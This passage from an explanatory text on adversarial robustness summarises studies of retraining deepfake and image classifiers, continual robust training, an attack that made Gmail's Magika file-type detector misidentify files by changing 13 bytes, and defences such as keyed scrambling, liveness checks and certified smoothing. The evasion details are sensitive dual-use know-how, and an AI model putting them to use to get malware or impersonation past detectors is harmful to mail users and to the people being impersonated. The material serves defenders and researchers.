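The defender adds the disguised file (0, 2) to the training data with the label "malicious" and retrains. The total no longer separates the classes, since the harmless file (2, 0) also adds up to 2. But a detector that flags every file with b above 1 gets all the training samples right. The attacker then hides b instead and submits (6, 0), which the new detector accepts, although the original one would have flagged it.

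A detector that flagged files where a was above 4 or b was above 1 would have caught all three versions, but nothing in the training data favoured that rule over the simpler one.

Classifiers also get worse without any attacker. People age, companies replace their cameras, and programmers adopt new tools, so genuine samples gradually stop resembling those in the training data. Retraining on recent genuine samples corrects this. A defender who mistakes this change for an attack may add more adversarial samples and increase false alarms further.

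The defender can't detect either problem with an old test set, because an unchanged classifier always gives the same answers on it. Detecting them requires new samples, and the pattern of errors on those samples suggests the cause.

| What gets worse | Likely cause | What to add to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on recent genuine samples | Genuine data have changed | Recent genuine samples |
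| Misses on imitations made by a new method | The attacker has changed | Imitations made by that method |
| Misses on a known attack, but only when it starts from recent data | Protection hasn't carried over to the new data | The known attack, applied to recent data |
| Misses on a known attack after an update | The update has weakened earlier protection | Samples of the old attacks alongside the new ones |

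### New attacks and new data in deepfake detection

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested retraining against both kinds of change. They trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real videos and fakes made by four face-altering methods. They then used three attacks on the detectors: a single gradient-sign step, projected gradient descent, and FPBA, which was designed for such detectors and also alters an image's frequency patterns. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 9/255.

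Each retrained version was trained from scratch on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% adversarial images. The table shows each attack's average success rate across the five detectors. The attacker made the images using an unprotected detector of the same design.

| Retrained on | Single step | Projected gradient descent | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| Single step | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
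| Projected gradient descent | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| FPBA | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |
| All three | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Retraining on one attack nearly eliminated that attack and weakened the others, which still succeeded 30% to 52% of the time. Adding a second attack to the training didn't reliably improve protection against the third. FPBA succeeded 35.7% of the time after training on projected gradient descent and the single-step attack, compared with 29.5% after training on projected gradient descent alone. The two attacks shared the same 20% of the training data, so each contributed fewer samples.

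The researchers repeated the tests on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. None of the detectors had been trained on this dataset. The next table shows the average success rate of all three attacks.

| Retrained on | Familiar collection, same design | Familiar collection, different design | New collection, same design | New collection, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
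| No attack | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, made using all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Retraining on samples made with several detectors protected well against an attacker whose model had a different design. But on the new collection, most forms of retraining left the detectors slightly worse than before. Results were worst when both the attack and the data were new. FPBA's success rate on the new collection rose from 45.5% against the original detectors to 64.1% against detectors retrained on the other two attacks.

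These figures don't fully separate the effect of the attack from that of ordinary change in the data. Serrano and colleagues counted every misclassified attacked image as a success, including any that the detector would have got wrong anyway. On unaltered images, the original detectors had an AUROC of 0.954 for the familiar collection but only 0.798 for the new one, so ordinary errors must account for part of the 53%. Retraining raised the AUROC for the new collection to between 0.817 and 0.829 and hardly changed it for the familiar one, where it was between 0.943 and 0.955. A general loss of accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain why the attacks became more successful.

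All the adversarial images came from attacks on the original detectors, so even the 1.1% describes an attacker who doesn't know about the retraining.

### Is retraining worth it?

The benchmark's method comes from *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), which reports about 130,000 tests on ordinary photographs. "DUMB" stands for three ways an attacker's model may differ from the defender's: dataset source, model architecture, and the balance of classes in the training data.

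The classifiers had to tell bicycles from motorcycles, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images from Google and one from Bing. They used three network designs, four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, and ten training methods, one of them without adversarial samples. This gave 240 combinations per task. Seven of the attacks used a model to search for an effective change, and six were simple alterations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it.

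The benefit of retraining was measured as the relative fall in an attack's success rate. If the rate falls from 50% to 10%, the benefit is 80%. If it rises from 2% to 4%, the benefit is −100%, although the attack succeeds on only 2 more images in every 100.

Retraining worked best against strong attacks. In the most successful method, the training attack adapted to the network and grew stronger as training continued. For attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, this method often cut the success rate by over 60%. On the bicycle task, the reduction reached 96.69%.

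In 20.53% of the comparisons, however, retraining raised the attack's success rate, with an average relative increase of 35.89%. Nearly three-quarters of these failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded no more than 20% of the time. In the failures where the attack had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, the relative increase was only 3% to 5%.

Failures were more common when the attacker's model differed from the defender's, but the published percentages can exaggerate this because some combinations were tested more often than others. Cases where both design and class balance differed made up 61% of the failures, but also half the tests. Cases where everything matched made up 1.6% of the failures and about 4% of the tests. As in the deepfake study, the attacker always used models without adversarial training.

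Most of the retraining methods changed the F1 score on unaltered images by less than 0.2%. The exception was training on both single-step and repeated-step attacks, which lowered it by 4.26% on average. On the hardest task, telling men from women, one network's score fell from 0.925 to 0.831. The deepfake detectors trained on three attacks had no similar loss, so adding more attacks doesn't always reduce accuracy.

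Marchiori and colleagues conclude that defenders should use adversarial training mainly against attacks that do serious damage. This seems right when the attacker has no inside knowledge, because the attack may already be unlikely to succeed. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) found that differences between the attacker's and defender's models weaken attacks even on unprotected networks. If an attack succeeds only 3% of the time, retraining can help only a little and may create a new weakness.

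### Training on several attacks and updating for new ones

A defender who knows several attacks can train on the average loss over all of them or, for each image, on the attack that causes the highest loss. The second method prepares the classifier for an attacker who tries all of these attacks, but it is slow because the defender must run every attack on every image. Retraining from scratch whenever a new attack appears makes it even slower.

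Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, instead update an existing classifier. They begin with ordinary adversarial training, then fine-tune the classifier (continue its training for a short time) whenever they learn of another attack. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone removes much of the classifier's protection against the old ones.

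To reduce this loss, they add a penalty to the training objective:

λ · average over images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of raw outputs for an unaltered image x, and x′ is an image that the chosen attack could make from it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the outputs for a photograph are (5, 1) and an attack can move them to (2, 5), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With λ = 0.5, this adds 2.5 to the loss. For a classifier whose outputs the attack can move by only 1, the penalty is 0.5.

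This can help with several attacks because they all start from the same image. If attack A moves the classifier's outputs by at most 1 and attack B by at most 2, the outputs for the two altered images are at most 3 apart. The losses under the two attacks then differ by at most 3M, where M is the most the loss can change when the outputs move by 1. Dai and colleagues prove a version of this bound for averages over a dataset, with an extra term for sampling error. However, the bound depends on how far each attack moves the outputs, and training can directly reduce that movement only for attacks the defender knows.

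They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, introduced one at a time. The first limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, the second (StAdv) shifted pixels slightly, the third limited the change to each colour value, and the fourth recoloured the image. The table shows accuracy after the last update. The "all four" column gives the share of images the classifier got right under every attack. "Mixed attacks" means that each batch of images used one known attack, chosen more often if the classifier was doing badly against it.

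| Updates used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under StAdv | Accuracy under all four | Hours for three updates | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41% | 3.93% | 2.49% | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 25.77% | 19.20% | 10.7 | 27.9 |
| Mixed attacks | 86.64% | 44.81% | 29.44% | 7.0 | 15.7 |
| Mixed attacks, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.50% | 34.92% | 9.7 | 26.9 |
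| Most damaging known attack for each image | 83.64% | 57.53% | 36.02% | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Continuing to train on old attacks preserved more protection than the penalty did, and using both worked better still. The classifier updated only on the newest attack had 54.5% accuracy under StAdv after learning to resist it, but 11.17% after one more update. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 47.33%.

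The penalty roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. Dai and colleagues describe the added time as small, but that is true only of the updates. Training on mixed attacks with the penalty took as long overall as training on the most damaging attack, and accuracy under all four attacks was about a point lower. The updates were faster, though, and clean accuracy was four points higher.

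Training from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks took 61 hours and gave 37.44% accuracy under all four. Training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning on the two other image datasets. A defender who can wait may therefore prefer to retrain from scratch occasionally and fine-tune in between.

The penalty also improved protection against some attacks that the classifier had not yet trained on. A classifier trained only on the first attack had 2.08% accuracy under StAdv without the penalty and 48.23% with it. The penalty helped much less against an attacker who could choose among attacks. In a separate test with 12 attacks and a weaker penalty, the share of images classified correctly under every attack rose from 0.10% to only 5.94%.

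Storing samples of old attacks is the simplest way to preserve protection, but the defender may not have enough of them. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that, in classifiers that learn new classes over time, adversarial samples speed up the loss of old knowledge, and adversarial training is less effective when the store is too small. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) proposes keeping separate defence components and choosing among them for each input. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to update a classifier with only a few samples of each new attack, which is often all that exists after a real incident.

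### Gmail's malware detection

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type, a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs examines it and may miss the malware. After this weakness was found, Google had to choose a defence for a system in daily use.

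Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Google had published the model and Gmail was using the same parameters, so the researchers could attack it directly. By changing 13 bytes, they made it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats while keeping the formats valid. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF between their own accounts, which showed that the weakness could affect the whole system, although the file also had to get past other checks.

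The researchers first tried replacing the public model with a private one trained from a different random starting point. An attacker who changed 10 bytes using one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time. Attackers who trained more substitutes did much better, and this was also true when the researchers changed the network's design or the parts of the file it read.

They also tried adversarial training and decided against it. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% for 15 bytes. When an attacker changed more bytes than were used in training, nearly every attack succeeded. They generated the training samples against the public model; generating them against the private model as it learned would have been a stronger form of the defence. But Gmail handles so many attachments that even a 2-point loss would affect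 a great many users.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before Magika reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block, and the model trains on scrambled files. Full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs, but a single round leaves enough of them to identify the file type. An attacker without the key can train substitute models with other keys, but those models learn from differently scrambled data. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

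| Model under attack | What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public model | The exact parameters | 13 | 90% |
| Private model with the secret-key defence | 512 substitutes trained with other keys | 50 | 20% |

The two rows differ in both the scrambling and the attacker's access to the parameters, so they don't isolate the effect of the scrambling. The increase from 13 to 50 bytes is a small obstacle. Nasr and colleagues note that most common formats have room for over 1,000 changed bytes, and nobody looks at the bytes when opening a file. The better evidence for the defence is that training hundreds of substitutes no longer brought the attacker close to the original success rate.

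The protection depends on keeping the key secret. An insider with the key and the parameters could attack the model directly, and someone who can submit many test files might find changes that work without having either. Even random changes can fool the model if there are enough of them.

### A procedure for upkeep

Dai and colleagues' definition of the problem is useful for planning updates. It sets one limit on losses from known attacks, a higher limit for recently discovered attacks, and a grace period for getting from the higher limit to the lower one. For example, a defender might let known attacks succeed at most 10% of the time and new ones at most 40%, with 14 days to get the new ones down to 10%. The defender also needs separate limits on the false alarm rate, overall and by group.

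1. **Measure regularly.** Each month, test the classifier on recent genuine samples and on newly made imitations from every known attack.
2. **Decide whether to retrain.** Retrain if a result exceeds its limit, or if an incident, a publication or the defender's own testing reveals a new attack that succeeds more than 10% of the time. When a new generator appears, test its output first, since the classifier may already handle it.
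3. **Vet the new samples.** Use evidence other than the classifier's own answer to label them. Check that each imitation still works, remove near-copies, and limit how many come from any one source. A small trial with and without the new samples can show whether they make the classifier worse.
4. **Train on old and new attacks together.** Include recent genuine samples, and keep some samples of every kind for testing.
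5. **Run the old attacks again.** Keep the programs that made the imitations as well as the imitations themselves, and use them on the updated classifier. Include attacks that used to do little damage, because those were the ones that most often improved after retraining in the tests by Marchiori and colleagues.
6. **Compare before release.** Keep the previous version in use if the new one exceeds a limit that the old one met. If neither meets every limit, send more cases to another check while work continues.

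Small test sets can mislead here too. A classifier that misses 10% of imitations still has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row.

Retraining on genuine samples alone also needs the full set of tests, because it can weaken protection in the same way as training on a new attack.

The defender should stop retraining and change the features when imitations and genuine samples overlap in all the features the classifier uses. Suppose the false alarm rate at 95% detection is 36%, as in the earlier bell-curve example with a distance of 2. If the rate stays there after the defender has retrained twice on thousands of correctly labelled imitations and tried another type of classifier, the features probably don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

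A new measurement can help even if it is no better than the old one. Suppose it also separates the classes by a distance of 2, and its errors are independent of the old one's. The best combination of the two separates the classes by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, which reduces false alarms from 36% to about 12%.

### What to add to retraining

The new measurement can also come from outside the classifier. The main options stop different imitations.

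| Addition | Can stop | Can't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | A photograph or screen held up to a camera | A live attacker wearing printed glasses | Some genuine users fail or need another attempt |
| Cryptographic authentication | Messages from a device that lacks the secret key | An attacker who has stolen the key or controls the device | Every device needs a protected key |
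| Human review | Changes that fool software but not people | Imitations that also look genuine to people | Reviewers' time |
| Certified smoothing | Small changes to an input that the classifier gets right | Large changes and imitations built from scratch | Many classifications for each input |

Suppose 20% of imitations fool a face classifier and 10% fool a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. If the errors are independent and a user must pass both, 2% of imitations succeed. If the checks wrongly reject 1% and 2% of genuine users, nearly 3% of genuine users fail at least one.

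The calculation doesn't hold if one change fools both checks. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump so that AI systems would misidentify him as Elon Musk, and Google's reverse image search also returned results about Musk. If a system had used the search to check its answer, the results would have appeared to confirm it. A second check is more useful if it relies on something the attacker hasn't altered, such as depth measured by a sensor. But an attacker who projects light onto their own face still has a real face, so even a perfect liveness check wouldn't reveal who they are.

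In cryptographic authentication, the receiver sends a random number, and the device uses its secret key to compute a reply that the receiver can check. Someone who has copied a radio transmitter's hardware flaws can't produce the reply without the key, however closely the imitation resembles a genuine sample. Replaying a recorded reply doesn't work either, because the next number will be different.

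Where devices can hold a key, decisions should usually be based on authentication, with the classifier's output as extra evidence. Authentication is less useful for detecting malware, since a valid signature shows who signed a program but not whether the program is harmless. It also can't show whether the right person is wearing a trusted watch.

Human review works well for photographs with very small changes, because the reviewer still sees the original face. It works less well for imitations that also convince people, such as the rewritten source code from earlier. Reviewers can examine only a small share of inputs, so some other check has to choose which ones they see. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised 1,094 alerts per 100,000 inputs, most of them false, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 36 hours. Imitations that the detector accepted reach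 a reviewer only if the defender also sends a random sample of accepted inputs for review.

### Certified smoothing

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Certified smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against all changes to an image below a certain size, including those from attacks not yet invented. The defender trains a classifier on noisy images. In use, the system makes many copies of each input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class the classifier predicts most often.

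Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change whose straight-line length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common class, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies.

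If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In a CIFAR-10 image with colour values between 0 and 1, a change of this length spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by about 3 steps out of 255.

The guarantee works because a small shift can't greatly change which noisy images the system is likely to produce. If the input moves by a distance s, the most common class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). In this example, a shift of 0.4 can reduce that probability from 90% to about 68% at worst, so the class remains the most common. At 0.64, the lower limit reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. More noise gives a larger radius if p_A stays the same, but noisier images are harder to classify, which tends to reduce p_A.

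A computer can't calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so it estimates them. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If the lower limit on the estimated probability of the most common class isn't above one half, the system gives no answer. At one millisecond per copy, certifying one image would take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a busy mail filter but might be acceptable for a few important decisions.

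The guarantee means that the classifier's answer won't change near a given input, but that answer may still be wrong. If a genuine photograph gets the right label with a radius of 0.64, nobody can impersonate another person by changing that photograph by less than 0.64. Printed glasses alter part of the face much more than this, so they can fall outside the guarantee.

The guarantee can preserve a genuine sample's correct label under small changes, but an imitation built from scratch has no genuine original. Suppose an attacker invents a day of activity, and the smoothed classifier assigns 90% of its noisy copies to the target and the other 10% to someone else. With σ = 0.5, the formula again gives a radius of 0.64, this time around the imitation. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees only that small changes to the invented day won't stop the classifier from accepting it as the target's.
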